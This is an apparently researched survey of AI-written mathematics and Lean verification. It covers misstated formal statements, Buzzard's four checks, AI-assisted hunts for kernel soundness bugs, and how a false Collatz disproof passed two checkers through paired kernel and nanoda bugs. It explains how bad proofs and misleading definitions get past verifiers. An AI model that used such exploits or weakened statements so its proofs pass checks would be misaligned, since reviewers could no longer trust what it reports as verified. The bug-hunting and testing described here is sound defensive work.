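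In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Benjamin Friedman, a postdoctoral mathematician in Montreal, responds to OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers on October 6, 2026. The company's models had worked an average of three hours per result. Friedman believes theorems that Lean has verified but calls this "basically an appeal to authority". He draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who concedes only when forced to. In Friedman's view, Lean automates the skeptic's role, but a mathematician who has never played that role does not personally know that the theorem is true. By this standard, most mathematicians who use the classification of finite simple groups were relying on authority long before Lean existed, because they have not read its 15,000 pages.

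In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston described the mathematician's task as advancing human understanding of mathematics. He thought the controversy over the four-color theorem came from people's wish to understand why the theorem was true and had little to do with doubts about its truth. As a young man he rapidly proved a series of results about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a few years other people were leaving the subject. He blamed this partly on papers that recorded his proofs without conveying how he thought. Avigad and colleagues fear similar harm on a larger scale, warning that a rushed effort to formalize everything could discourage good research and set mathematics back by decades.

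One reply to Thurston is that not everyone who uses mathematics needs to understand it. Hales writes that what matters to him is the consistency of mathematics and its "unparalleled reliability in support of science and civilization". An engineer who applies a theorem needs it to be true and can often do without an explanation. Another reply is that the explanation may come later. A commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), a mathematician's account on the social network Mastodon, predicts that humans will eventually read the new AI proofs, correct them where necessary and write enlightening versions, but that this will take time. Anthropic's middle position is that a formal proof should not replace an exposition for people, but may be the only feasible way to keep up with the volume of AI-written results. These replies show that a verified but unexplained proof can be useful in the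 meantime, provided the verification is sound, though they do not show that Thurston was wrong about what mathematicians value.

### Making machine-written proofs shorter and clearer

The sphere packing problem, which asks how densely equal balls can fill space, gives some idea of how much a machine-written proof can shrink. According to Hales, the company Math, Inc. used AI to formalize the solution in 24 dimensions in about 500,000 lines, later pruned to about 200,000. For the 8-dimensional case, *Progress in Formalizing Sphere Packing in Dimension 8* (2026) reports that the company's system, Gauss, expanded an existing project from about 20,000 lines to 80,000 in five days, and a further pass reduced the total to 60,000. The team found the proof harder to clean up than to generate, partly because Gauss often repeated the same local patterns. They were then trying to bring the code up to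 Mathlib's standards. By October, Avigad and colleagues reported that the original team had found it better to discard the AI-written code and start again, still with plenty of help from AI.

*Tao's Equational Proof Challenge Accepted (Technical Report)* (2026) describes using automated provers to look for shorter versions of 1,431 proofs that one algebraic law follows from another. The average length fell from 6.6 steps to 4.5. The largest reduction was from 151 steps, which few people would try to follow, to 10, which fit on a page.

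AI can also shorten proofs. *ProofOptimizer* (2025) describes a language model trained to simplify Lean proofs, with a focus on the long ones that leading AI provers produce. The training needed no human examples of simplification because Lean's kernel can automatically check that a shorter version still proves the theorem. *Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that the model removed more than half of the proof length on benchmarks of competition problems.

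None of these reductions would make the largest proofs readable. Cutting the Fermat proof by 60%, as in the 24-dimensional case, would leave more than 5 million lines. Much greater reductions are sometimes possible, but readers can't count on them. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It had 17 million lines, and Michael Rubinstein confirmed a version with 76,000 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). A shorter proof can also be harder to read, since one call to a powerful tactic may hide reasoning that ten explicit lines would have shown.

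Explaining proofs clearly may help readers more than compressing them. The commentator quoted by theHigherGeometer says that most or all of OpenAI's papers were hard even for experts to read. A colleague asked Claude to rewrite one and got a better version, which suggests OpenAI could have done the same before publishing. AI systems can also produce work that people learn from. Avigad and colleagues praise OpenAI's result on the unit distance conjecture, a problem about distances between points, and Anthropic's work on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function. They report that other mathematicians have since built on both.

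Programmers have always had to understand code that other people wrote, and proofs in Lean are programs in a precise sense, so some of what is known about making programs comprehensible may apply to proofs. Letovsky (2026) raises this possibility in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, drawing on his doctoral research in the 1980s, for which he recorded programmers thinking aloud as they maintained software. But people also have to check an AI's explanation of a proof, however clear, because it may describe a tidier argument than the one the kernel accepted.

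### Statements that do not mean what they seem to

Even a one-line formal statement can be wrong. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem which says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n is at least 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right, and Lean accepts it as a well-formed statement, but it is false because Lean's natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. The version in *Mathematics in Lean* avoids this by requiring that x·y·z ≠ 0.

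Nobody could prove Buzzard's faulty version in a sound system, so trying to prove it would expose the mistake. But an AI asked to settle the question could disprove it in one line, and a careless reader might announce that Fermat was wrong. A statement that is too weak causes more trouble, because it has a valid proof. Suppose someone tried to exclude zero by adding a condition but typed a < 0 instead of a > 0. No natural number is less than 0, so the theorem would apply to no numbers. Its proof would be trivial, and every checker would be right to accept it.

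An expert in Lean could spot either mistake in seconds, but the classification of finite simple groups is much harder to inspect. A group is a collection of transformations that can be combined and reversed, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. The finite simple groups are the indivisible pieces from which all finite groups are built. According to the theorem, every finite simple group is a cyclic group of prime order, an alternating group on at least five symbols, a member of one of sixteen infinite families "of Lie type", or one of 26 exceptions called sporadic groups. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

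Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of AI agents for 24 days to produce the formal proof. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, count about 2.05 million declarations (definitions and theorems). The final statement takes only a few lines, but it names every group on the list, and each name needs a definition. According to Xena, the file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 files in Tau Ceti, a library of AI-written Lean code. About 5,600 of those lines contain the relevant definitions. Most of the sporadic groups are not yet defined in Mathlib, where human experts would have reviewed the definitions.

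Those 5,600 lines are about 0.01% of the whole formalization, and a specialist could read them in a few weeks. As of mid-November, Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups. He wrote that by far the strongest evidence for the statement was that Axiom's code proves it.

A machine-checked proof of the classification would rule out errors in the definitions that leave a simple group off the list. If the definition of the Monster mistakenly described some other group, the real Monster would be missing from the list, the theorem would be false, and a sound checker would not accept any proof of it. But a proof would not rule out definitions that let too much in. If the definition of one of the infinite families were so loose that every finite simple group satisfied it, the theorem would be true and nearly worthless. The same would happen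 if the definition of "simple" were too strict, since the theorem would then cover fewer groups than it should. To exclude these errors, someone has to read the definitions or prove further theorems about them.

The Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, raises the same difficulty. Xena mentions a formal statement of it that needs more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

Sometimes the formal statement is sound but is not the paper's main theorem. Of the 290 theorems in OpenAI's release that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts around 38, or 13%, whose code does not state the main theorem of the paper. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is a corollary from later in the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the headline results, and Buzzard suspects that the company published before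 some of the formalizations were complete. Still, a reader who learns only that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that Lean has checked its main theorem. Avigad and colleagues add that many of the paired papers and Lean files differ in subtle or significant ways.

### Buzzard's four questions

Buzzard proposes four questions for anyone relying on a Lean proof, particularly one written by AI. *The Footprint Moved*, a report from the AI-written website Artificial Wasteland, quotes all four and applies them to the site's own proofs.

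1. "Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?" The reader has to find the main formal theorem, read it with its definitions, and compare it with the claim in the paper. The misstated Fermat theorem fails here, as do the 38 OpenAI papers if someone takes their code as a proof of the main result.
2. "Does the code compile?" Someone has to run the source files in a sandbox, on a machine large enough for the job. Until then, all they have is text that resembles a proof.
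3. "Does the code prove the theorem as stated?" Code can compile while part of the proof is missing or depends on an extra axiom. The reader can ask Lean to list the theorem's axioms, and can use the comparator to confirm that the submitted code proves the statement in a trusted file.
4. "Does the code exploit a bug in Lean’s official kernel?" A second kernel with separately written code can recheck the proof. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes a command, included since Lean 4.35.0, that exports a whole project and runs it through the official kernel and four others.

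Only the first question requires mathematical judgment. The other three are largely mechanical for anyone with enough computing power and a trusted version of the statement. According to Xena, many of the OpenAI papers had not been checked on all four questions by mid-November, although Buzzard had no reason to expect failures.

Artificial Wasteland applied the questions to 26 Lean files. After repairs, six kernels accepted every file. The other questions had revealed more problems. Two files no longer compiled under the current version of Lean. Eight theorems depended on the axiom of choice, although they were listed on the site as not depending on it. Nobody had edited those theorems, but a Lean update had changed which library result their proofs used. Thirteen statements on the site were stronger than what the files proved. These results come from one small website's review of its own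 work, so they are weak evidence about AI-written proofs in general. They do show that several kernels can accept a proof whose English description is wrong.

### Why more checkers cannot repair a wrong statement

Every checker receives the same proof term and formal statement, but not the theorem the reader had in mind, so no checker can compare the two statements. If the formal statement is wrong but its proof is valid, every correct checker will accept the proof.

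A set of small tests confirms this. Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, a pseudonymous report, built seven tiny Lean files, six of them misleading. The axiom list exposed two that relied on an added axiom or a missing proof, and rechecking with a kernel exposed one that had avoided the kernel the first time. Every checker accepted the other three:

- 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system whose only element is 0, where both sides are equal to 0;
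- 2 + 2 = 5 with a "+" that the file had redefined to add an extra 1;
- a theorem that 1 is prime, under a definition of "prime" that left out the condition that the number must be at least 2.

The kernels worked correctly in all of these cases. Each theorem is true of the objects its file defines, and only someone who reads the definitions will see the problem.

Adding checkers doesn't reduce the risk that the statement itself is wrong. Let s be the chance of that, and let q be the chance that a given checker accepts an invalid proof of a correctly stated theorem. If k checkers fail independently, the chance that the reader is misled is about s + (1 − s)·qᵏ. For illustration, if s = 5% and q = 1%, the risk is 5.95% with one checker and 5.01% with two, and it never falls below 5% however many are added. In this example, halving s would reduce the risk more than adding any number of checkers.

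The most direct way to reduce s is to have someone other than the prover write the statement. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, called for the Lean community to prepare "challenge files" that state well-known open problems with the proof left blank. Experts can examine such a file at leisure, and the comparator can then test any submission against it. In the same discussion, Timothy Chow pointed out that this is much easier for a famous conjecture than for an ordinary lemma in a new paper. An average referee would find it very hard to check that the Lean lemma matches the one in the text, even if the author is honest and helpful. Google DeepMind's *Formal Papers*, which shows AI-written formal statements beside their sources, carries a warning that people still need to check that the two match.

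Another approach to long definitions is for two people or teams to define the same object separately and then prove in Lean that their definitions agree. A mistake would then go unnoticed only if it occurred in both versions. Höhn (2026), in *A constructive ATLAS of finite simple groups in Lean*, already constructs 15 of the 26 sporadic groups and proves facts about them, including the number of elements in each. Someone could use Lean to prove that Axiom's definitions describe the same 15 groups. The other 11, including the Monster, would still need a second definition, and a person would still have to read at least one definition of each group to know that it describes the right one.

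## AI-assisted searches for bugs in Rocq and Lean, March to August 2026

Rocq had a long record of soundness bugs before anyone used AI to look for them. In 2020, when the prover was still called Coq, Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues estimated an average of about one critical bug a year. Few users worried, because triggering such a bug usually takes an odd combination of features that no ordinary proof contains, so an honest author was unlikely to hit one by accident. But someone who wants a checker to accept a false theorem will look for such combinations on purpose, and an AI system can try far more of them than a person can.

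Lean had a cleaner record until its developers moved to Lean 4, the current version. They rewrote almost everything except the old C++ kernel, which they kept and extended. The additions included fast arithmetic on very large numbers, a built-in way to read one component of a structured value, and nested inductive types, data types defined using another type, such as a tree that holds a list of smaller trees. *Lean4Lean* (2024), a paper by Mario Carneiro, reports that some soundness bugs were introduced during the move and that Lean's record was "no longer spotless". The redesign also made the existing independent checkers unusable. Several of the bugs that AI systems found in 2026 are in the kernel additions that Carneiro lists.

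### Nanoda and lean4lean

Two programs, nanoda and lean4lean, are now the ones usually used to recheck Lean proofs. Chris Bailey wrote nanoda in Rust, and *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) calls it the main external checker. Carneiro wrote lean4lean in Lean itself, partly so that he could state and prove theorems about the checker. His paper *Lean4Lean* describes it as the first complete checker for Lean 4 apart from the official one. It could check all of Mathlib, and it ran 20% to 50% slower than the official kernel.

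Lean4lean is less independent than nanoda. Carneiro derived it directly from the official C++ kernel, and Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"* warns that it probably shares some bugs with that kernel and is "not really an independent implementation". Nanoda has its own code, so a slip in one line of the C++ kernel would reappear there only by coincidence. But both programs are based on the same understanding of the same logic, and two people can misunderstand a difficult rule in the same way.

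Being separate from the official kernel doesn't make a checker more reliable. Nanoda has also had soundness bugs, and the Lean Kernel Arena keeps tests for them. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes a bug in the way nanoda checked the computation rules for a data type. Nanoda should have worked out the rules itself and compared them with those in the export file, but it compared the file's rules with themselves, so the check could never fail. A file could therefore supply a wrong rule for computing with natural numbers, which led to a proof of False. The official kernel rejected the file containing that proof.

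Another nanoda bug concerned universe levels, the numbers that Lean attaches to types so that no type can contain itself. A checker often has to confirm that one level is no higher than another. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "level-imax-leq"* describes how nanoda dropped an added 1 in some of these comparisons, so that in the simplest case it accepted that 1 is less than or equal to 0. Both bugs let nanoda accept proofs of False until Bailey fixed them.

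### Stérin's experiment in March

In March 2026 the computer scientist Tristan Stérin used Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, to look for proofs of False in several checkers. The search used about 72 hours of computing, and experts gave the model tips on where to look. It found seven proofs of False in Rocq, two in nanoda, one in lean4lean and none in Lean's official kernel. If each of the seven Rocq proofs used a separate bug, the search found about as many Rocq bugs as people had been finding in seven years.

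The results don't establish that Lean's kernel was sounder than Rocq's, because the tips for Rocq were better, as Stérin himself noted. An expert who knows which features have caused trouble before can save a model most of the search.

Later findings weaken the comparison further. The Lean Kernel Arena has rerun old releases of the official kernel on bad proofs that people discovered in the summer. Version 4.28.0, from around the time of Stérin's experiment, accepts at least three of them, which depend on three different bugs. So the kernel probably contained at least three soundness bugs in March, and the search missed them all. If the search had the same independent chance d of finding each of three bugs, its chance of finding none would be (1 − d)³, which is 12.5% if d is one half and 51% if d is one fifth. Finding no bugs in Lean is what one would expect of a search that was fairly weak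 on that kernel.

The positive results don't have this problem, because a proof of False that a checker accepts is conclusive evidence of a bug, whoever gave the tips. The experiment showed that a commercially available model could find such proofs for three of the four checkers with a few days of computing, which makes a low historical rate of bugs less reassuring.

### OpenAI's search in Lean's kernel

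On July 22, Lean's developers fixed a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Lean (2026), an attacker could use it only by running hostile code in the kernel's own process. A few days later, a false disproof of the Collatz conjecture exposed a more serious kernel bug. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then helped the Lean FRO, the nonprofit that develops Lean, examine the kernel with an AI system specialized in cybersecurity.

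According to de Moura, Selsam's first round led to six corrections, and nanoda caught every mistake involved. The release notes from Lean for version 4.33.0, dated August 10, classify three of the six as soundness bugs, one as a possible soundness issue and two as neither. The three soundness bugs were:

- The kernel could fail to recognize a proposition. Lean places propositions at universe level 0, but a file can write that level as a longer expression that simplifies to 0, and the kernel did not always simplify it.
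- The kernel creates helper definitions with reserved names when it processes nested types. A file could use such a name for its own definition and cause a clash. The kernel now rejects these names.
- The module system, which controls what one Lean file can see of another, contained an error that affected soundness.

Only the first of these bugs could get past the comparator. All of them required someone to send a definition directly to the kernel, because the elaborator would not have produced it. The elaborator therefore protects honest users, but a hostile author can bypass it by writing the compiled file by hand.

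In a second round using OpenAI's internal models, Selsam found three more ways to prove False in Lean. The developers released fixes in version 4.33.1 on August 21 and encouraged everyone on an earlier version to upgrade. According to Lean's later release notes for version 4.34.0, ordinary source code would not trigger any of the three bugs, but they matter for proofs from an untrusted source.

### A cache that changed the kernel's answers

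The most intricate of the three bugs was in a cache where the kernel records which expressions it has found equal, to avoid comparing them again. If the kernel had found A equal to B and B equal to C, the old cache put all three in one group, and the kernel could then treat A and C as equal without comparing them.

This shortcut is harmless for mathematical equality, but the kernel's test is incomplete, meaning it sometimes fails to recognize equal expressions. A direct comparison of A with C could fail even though the other two comparisons had succeeded. According to the notes for Lean 4.33.1, the result of a test could therefore depend on which tests the kernel had run before.

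Hashes made it possible to control the inconsistency. A hash is a short number computed from an expression, and different expressions rarely share one. The kernel looked in its groups only when two expressions had the same hash, and otherwise compared them directly. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* describes a file in which two different expressions had matching hashes at one stage of the check but not at a later one. The kernel therefore treated the pair as equal at the first stage and unequal at the later one.

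That was enough to derive a contradiction. When a file defines a new data type, the kernel generates a recursor, the general rule for induction and recursion on that type. It works out the recursor's type in one pass and its computation rules in another. Because the answer changed between the passes, the recursor's type required an induction hypothesis that the computation rule left out. Inconsistent answers were enough to cause this mismatch, even if no single comparison was wrong.

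An OpenAI agent built two exploits from this bug. Nanoda and a new checker by Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, rejected both, as did lean4lean in the Arena. The official kernel now stores only the exact pairs it has compared, so its results no longer depend on the order of earlier comparisons. The developers also added a check on every recursor the kernel generates. Previously, the kernel installed these recursors without rechecking them.

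### A missing test that nanoda shared

The next bug concerned the difference between proofs and data. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, a rule known as proof irrelevance. This is convenient because mathematicians rarely care which proof of a lemma they use, but it means that definitions must not be able to read out a true-or-false value stored in a proof. Otherwise, one proof could store "true" and another proof of the same proposition could store "false". Since Lean treats the two proofs as equal, true would equal false, which is a contradiction.

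The kernel therefore has to check whether something is a proposition before allowing data to be read out of it. It did this by simplifying an expression and inspecting the result. In some specially built files, the simplification got stuck partway. The kernel should have rejected these files because the check was inconclusive. Instead, it wrongly treated the thing as not a proposition and allowed the data to be read, which led to a proof of False.

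Nanoda accepted the same bad proof. Lean's developers believe that lean4lean never had the bug, and it rejects the proof in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-subst-prop"*. Their origins would suggest the reverse, since lean4lean descends from the official code and nanoda does not. A likely explanation is that anyone writing a check for whether something is a proposition can easily treat it as a yes-or-no question and forget that the program may be unable to answer it.

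The repair took two attempts because the kernel's code for data types contained a second copy of the old test, which the developers had to correct separately. The official kernel now stops with an error if it can't reach a definite answer.

One of the agent's two exploits of the cache also ended by reading data out of a proposition. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* records that an entry called still-nanoda rejected this exploit but accepted the simpler proof that didn't involve the cache. A checker that lacks a necessary test can still reject a bad proof if the proof also relies on another bug that the checker doesn't have.

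### Errors below the kernel's logic

Selsam's last bug was in the runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program uses. The runtime counts the references to each object in memory and frees the object when the count falls to zero. It stored this count in 32 bits, so a specially built input could push it past its maximum and make it wrap around. The runtime might then free memory that the kernel was still using. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could extend this into a proof of False.

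Even a careful reading of the kernel's logical rules would not have revealed this mistake. Nanoda was safe because it doesn't run on the Lean runtime. Lean4lean does, so reimplementing the same rules does not by itself protect against this mistake.

The developers found a similar weakness in GMP, a widely used library for arithmetic on very large numbers. Versions before 6.3.0 contain bugs that can make Lean give incorrect results in rare cases. Lean's official Linux releases had been using version 6.1.2, inherited from an old set of software packages. Lean now requires 6.3.0 or later. By default, it also does not compute whole numbers larger than 128 megabytes, partly to limit GMP to well-tested kinds of arithmetic.

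Between July 22 and August 21, Lean's developers released fixes for eight soundness bugs, all found with the help of AI: Hulin's, the one behind the Collatz disproof, and six of Selsam's. Coq's average had been one a year. The higher number doesn't mean that Lean's kernel was getting worse. The Arena's tests show that some of the bugs had been there for months, and the number of bugs found depends on how hard people look. Coq's average was low partly because people had looked so little.

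### Which checkers accepted which bad proofs

The table covers the Lean bugs relevant to independent checking, including the two in nanoda. "Accepts" means that a version of the checker from before the fix accepted a bad proof or could have accepted one. A dash means that the developers reported no result for that checker.

| Mistake | Who found it | Official kernel | Nanoda | Lean4lean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
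| Part of a nested type left unchecked (Collatz) | Ramana Kumar; Kiran Gopinathan reported it | Accepts | An outdated version accepts, through a separate bug | Accepts |
| Level 0 not recognized in a longer expression | Selsam, with AI | Accepts | Rejects | – |
| Clash with reserved names | Selsam, with AI | Accepts | Rejects | – |
| Error in the module system | Selsam, with AI | Accepts | Rejects | – |
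| Cache of earlier comparisons | Selsam, with AI | Accepts | Rejects | Rejects |
| Missing test on propositions | Selsam, with AI | Accepts | Accepts | Rejects |
| Overflowing reference count | Selsam, with AI | Accepts | Not affected | Uses the affected runtime |
| File's rules compared with themselves | – | Rejects | Accepts | Declined the test at first, now rejects |
| Wrong comparison of universe levels | – | Rejects | Accepts | Rejects |

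Nanoda would have rejected five of the seven bad proofs that the official kernel accepted, and the official kernel would have rejected both of the proofs that exploited nanoda alone. This is good evidence for running a second checker. Of the remaining two of the seven, one relied on a mistake that both programs made in the proposition test, while the Collatz proof needed a separate mistake in each program. De Moura takes the need for two separate mistakes as a sign that checking with an independent kernel still works, provided that users keep both programs up to date.

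The table probably makes the second checker look more reliable than it is, however. Most of these bad proofs came from a search aimed at the official kernel, so they weren't designed to fool nanoda. An attacker who knew that both programs would run could look for a proof that passes both. Mistakes that every checker shares are also harder to notice, because they don't produce the disagreements that alert developers to a bug.

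### The Lean Kernel Arena

Each test in the Lean Kernel Arena is an export file containing either valid proofs, which a checker should accept, or invalid ones, which it should reject. A checker may decline a test that uses a feature it doesn't support, and a crash or timeout also counts as declining. The arena ranks checkers first by how few invalid proofs they accept, then by how few valid ones they reject, and then by speed.

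In late November 2026 Lean Kernel Arena listed 36 entries, including checkers written in Haskell, COBOL, Fortran, assembly language and the typesetting language TeX. Its tests consisted of 97 invalid proofs and 150 valid ones. The official kernel gave the expected answer on all 247. Nanoda rejected all 97 invalid proofs, accepted 148 of the valid ones and declined the other two. Of the 36 entries, 27 accepted no invalid proofs, and the other nine accepted between one and six each.

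The Arena is useful mainly because it keeps tests for known bugs, so developers of other checkers can find out within seconds whether their programs have the same ones. The tests also catch old mistakes that return when somebody rewrites part of a checker. The suite includes small exercises that each cover one feature of the logic, which helps people writing a new checker from scratch.

A perfect score is much weaker evidence about bugs that nobody has found. The official kernel accepted the cache exploit in version 4.33.0 and rejects it now because the developers learned of the bug and fixed it. The suite has grown quickly as people discover more bugs. An earlier page, Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"*, lists that program as scoring 49 out of 49 on invalid proofs, about half the number in the November suite.

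The 97 invalid proofs are not a random sample of the bad proofs a checker might be given, so passing every test doesn't put a statistical limit on the share of bad proofs it accepts. People chose most of the 97 because some checker had failed on them or plausibly might, and an attacker will deliberately use a bad proof that isn't in the suite. If the sample were random, passing every test would show with 95% confidence that the checker accepts fewer than about 3% of bad proofs.

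The number of entries also overstates the number of independent checkers. Sonanoda is derived from nanoda's code, and several other entries are variants of one program. In the November results, six entries accepted the same invalid proof, which concerned the computation rules for nested types. Four of the six form two pairs of related programs, but the other two have different names and are written in different programming languages.

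Some disagreements between checkers don't indicate a soundness bug. The Arena has 30 further tests with no expected answer, for corner cases that a checker may reasonably accept or reject. In one, the official kernel rejects an unusual nested type that nanoda and lean4lean accept. The official kernel became stricter on this point in August as a precaution. Someone who sees two checkers disagree about an AI-written proof therefore has to find out why before concluding that the proof is bad or a checker is broken.

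Rejecting a valid proof is a safer mistake than accepting an invalid one, but it is still a problem. In November lean4lean accepted none of the 97 invalid proofs, but it rejected seven valid ones, so anyone who required its agreement would have turned those away. One of the seven was a 1.5-gigabyte file, named after the Navier–Stokes and Euler equations, that the official kernel and nanoda both accepted.

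## The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture that passed two checkers

Mathematicians have failed for nearly a century to prove or disprove the Collatz conjecture. It concerns a simple procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even or multiplies it by 3 and adds 1 if it is odd, and then repeats with the result. Starting from 6, the sequence is 6, 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1. Some take far longer than 6, such as 27, which climbs as high as 9,232 and needs 111 steps. Extensive testing has found no counterexample, as Paulson notes in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026).

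Disproving the conjecture requires showing that at least one starting number never reaches 1, because its sequence either enters a different loop or grows without limit. In July 2026 the official Lean kernel and nanoda both accepted a proof that such a number exists, but the proof worked by first deriving False. The conjecture is still open, according to ProofAtlas, a website for AI-assisted mathematics. It lists a partial result by Lech Mazur from September 2026, which states that a fixed positive share of starting numbers n reach 1 within 10.46 × ln(n) steps. The number 27 is not one of them, because it takes more than its limit of about 34 steps.

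### From the repository to the patch

Ramana Kumar published the disproof in a public repository on July 25. He had produced it with AI assistance, and it contained no `sorry`. Kumar is a co-author of Candle, a theorem prover with a proof of its own correctness, and he deliberately used the bug as a demonstration while launching a company that relies on Candle. He therefore had an interest in showing that ordinary kernels can fail, but this doesn't affect whether the bug was real.

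People who examined the proof soon saw that it was bogus, and so did Claude when reviewers asked it. On July 28, Kiran Gopinathan removed the Collatz material, leaving a small proof of False, and reported it to Lean's developers as issue 14576. De Moura reports that they posted a fix one hour later. Joachim Breitner reviewed the fix and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

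It helped the reviewers that a sudden answer to a famous problem makes people suspicious. A year earlier, Sweeney (2025), in *Alleged Collatz Conjecture proof*, had asked other Lean users about a supposed proof of the conjecture posted online. Within five minutes, Michael Rothgang replied that a proof of only 140 lines seemed impossible. Readers would have no such reason to suspect a false lemma deep inside a proof of 13 million lines.

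The security company VulnCheck lists every Lean release before 4.32.2 as affected and rates the bug's severity as medium, 6.8 out of 10, in *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections*. The score is fairly low because an attack requires the victim to run the attacker's code, and because the bug doesn't expose private data or stop the system from working. These criteria make sense for most software, but they understate the problem for a theorem prover, whose whole purpose is to give correct verdicts.

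The comparator did not protect users either. It keeps the author's code away from the kernel, which was enough to stop the July 22 bug. But Kumar's faulty definition could go into the export file as data, so a kernel on a clean machine would accept it too. *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), in the Lean Language Reference, therefore advises anyone who might receive malicious proofs to update nanoda as well as Lean.

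### Inductive types and why a kernel must check them

The bug was in the part of the kernel that handles inductive types. The definition of an inductive type lists every way to build a value of that type, and each way is called a constructor. The natural numbers have two constructors, 0 and the successor operation. A list of numbers is either the empty list or a number followed by a list.

Users don't have to prove anything to define an inductive type, so the kernel has to refuse definitions that would make the logic contradictory. The standard example is a type B with one constructor, which builds a value of B from any function that turns values of B into proofs of False. If Lean allowed this definition, a contradiction would follow in three steps:

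1. Take any value b of type B. It contains a function that turns values of B into proofs of False. Applying that function to b itself gives a proof of False.
2. Step 1 describes a general method for turning any value of B into a proof of False. Call this method g.
3. The constructor accepts g, because g is a function of the required kind, and builds a value of B from it. Applying g to that value gives a proof of False, this time without assuming anything.

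Kernels prevent this with a positivity rule. Roughly, a constructor may not take a function whose input is the type being defined. B breaks the rule, so Lean rejects it.

The rule is harder to apply to nested inductive types, such as a type Tree whose nodes hold lists of smaller trees. The definition of Tree uses the existing type List, with Tree as the element type. Whether this is safe depends on how List's definition uses its element type, so the kernel must check that definition too.

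Lean's kernel handles this by creating an auxiliary type, a copy of List specialized to this definition. A value of the auxiliary type is either empty or a tree followed by another value of the auxiliary type. This gives the kernel two ordinary types that refer to each other, which it can check by the usual rules. It then replaces the copy with List.

Nested types are useful for describing the syntax of programming languages, where an expression may contain a list of smaller expressions. Researchers were still working out the right rules for them in January 2026, when the talk *Nested Inductive Types for Rocq and Lean* described both provers' support as inadequate and proposed a new positivity rule. Paulson would rather keep such support out of the kernel and construct nested types from a few basic axioms.

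### The argument that disappeared

Kumar's proof depended on a phantom parameter, which is a parameter of a type that none of the type's constructors mention. It serves only as a label, and programmers use it to keep similar things apart. For example, a type Length might store a single number and take a unit as its parameter. Lengths in meters and lengths in feet then have different types, so nobody can add one to the other by accident.

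Suppose that someone defines a labeled list in the same way, with one parameter for the type of its elements and a phantom parameter for a label. They then define a tree whose nodes hold labeled lists of smaller trees. Before the fix, the kernel processed the definition of the tree as follows:

1. It found the labeled list inside the definition of the tree, with a particular expression supplied as the label.
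2. It wrote the auxiliary type by copying the labeled list's constructors. None of them mentions the label, so the label did not appear anywhere in the copy.
3. It type-checked the copy and found nothing wrong.
4. It put the original labeled list back, including the label, and accepted the definition of the tree.

So the kernel accepted a definition containing an expression it had never checked. That expression could be ill-typed, which means it breaks the logic's rules for what can be combined, as "3 plus the empty list" does. A kernel works on the assumption that everything it has already accepted is well typed, and Kumar's proof put an ill-typed expression there to derive False.

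De Moura stresses that this was a programming mistake, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean. Lean's logic does not permit ill-typed arguments, and the fix was to check the arguments before they disappear. If the logic had been contradictory, every correct checker would have accepted the bad proof, and the developers would have had to change the rules.

Arthur Adjedj raised a related case that the first fix did not cover. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-nonuniform-param"*, the argument has the correct type but is a fixed value where the definition's own parameter belongs. Nobody has derived False from this. The positivity rule already excludes the more worrying version, in which the inner type stores values that depend on the argument. The developers still added a second check to the official kernel to confirm that the arguments behave as parameters.

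### Why nanoda accepted the proof too

Nanoda checked the argument that the official kernel skipped, but it had a different bug. A projection is an expression that reads one component of a structured value, such as the first entry of a pair, and it includes the name of the type it reads from. Nanoda didn't check that name, so it could accept a projection that made no sense.

To exploit two unrelated bugs and get a proof past both programs, an attacker needs a single step that both wrongly accept, each because of its own bug. If one lemma in a file exploits the official kernel's bug and another exploits nanoda's, nanoda will reject the first lemma and the official kernel will reject the second, so neither program will accept the whole file.

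The phantom argument made such a step possible because the official kernel would accept any expression in that position, so the expression only had to get past nanoda. Kumar's proof put a faulty projection there, which the official kernel never checked and nanoda checked but wrongly accepted. This is why the developers wrote in the notes for version 4.32.2 that the nature of the bug allowed it to be combined with unrelated bugs in an external checker. Most kernel bugs give an attacker less freedom. If the official kernel wrongly accepts only one particular kind of expression, the attack works only if the second checker also wrongly accepts that kind.

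Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug independently, and the fix came a week before Gopinathan's report, or about four days before Kumar published his repository. The version of nanoda that accepted the disproof was therefore outdated. The latest version available on July 25 would have rejected the file.

### Copied code in lean4lean

Running lean4lean as a third checker would not have helped. Mario Carneiro had ported its code for inductive types from the official kernel, and the port lacked the same check. The three programs contained only two different mistakes, and the expression that passed nanoda also passed lean4lean unchanged.

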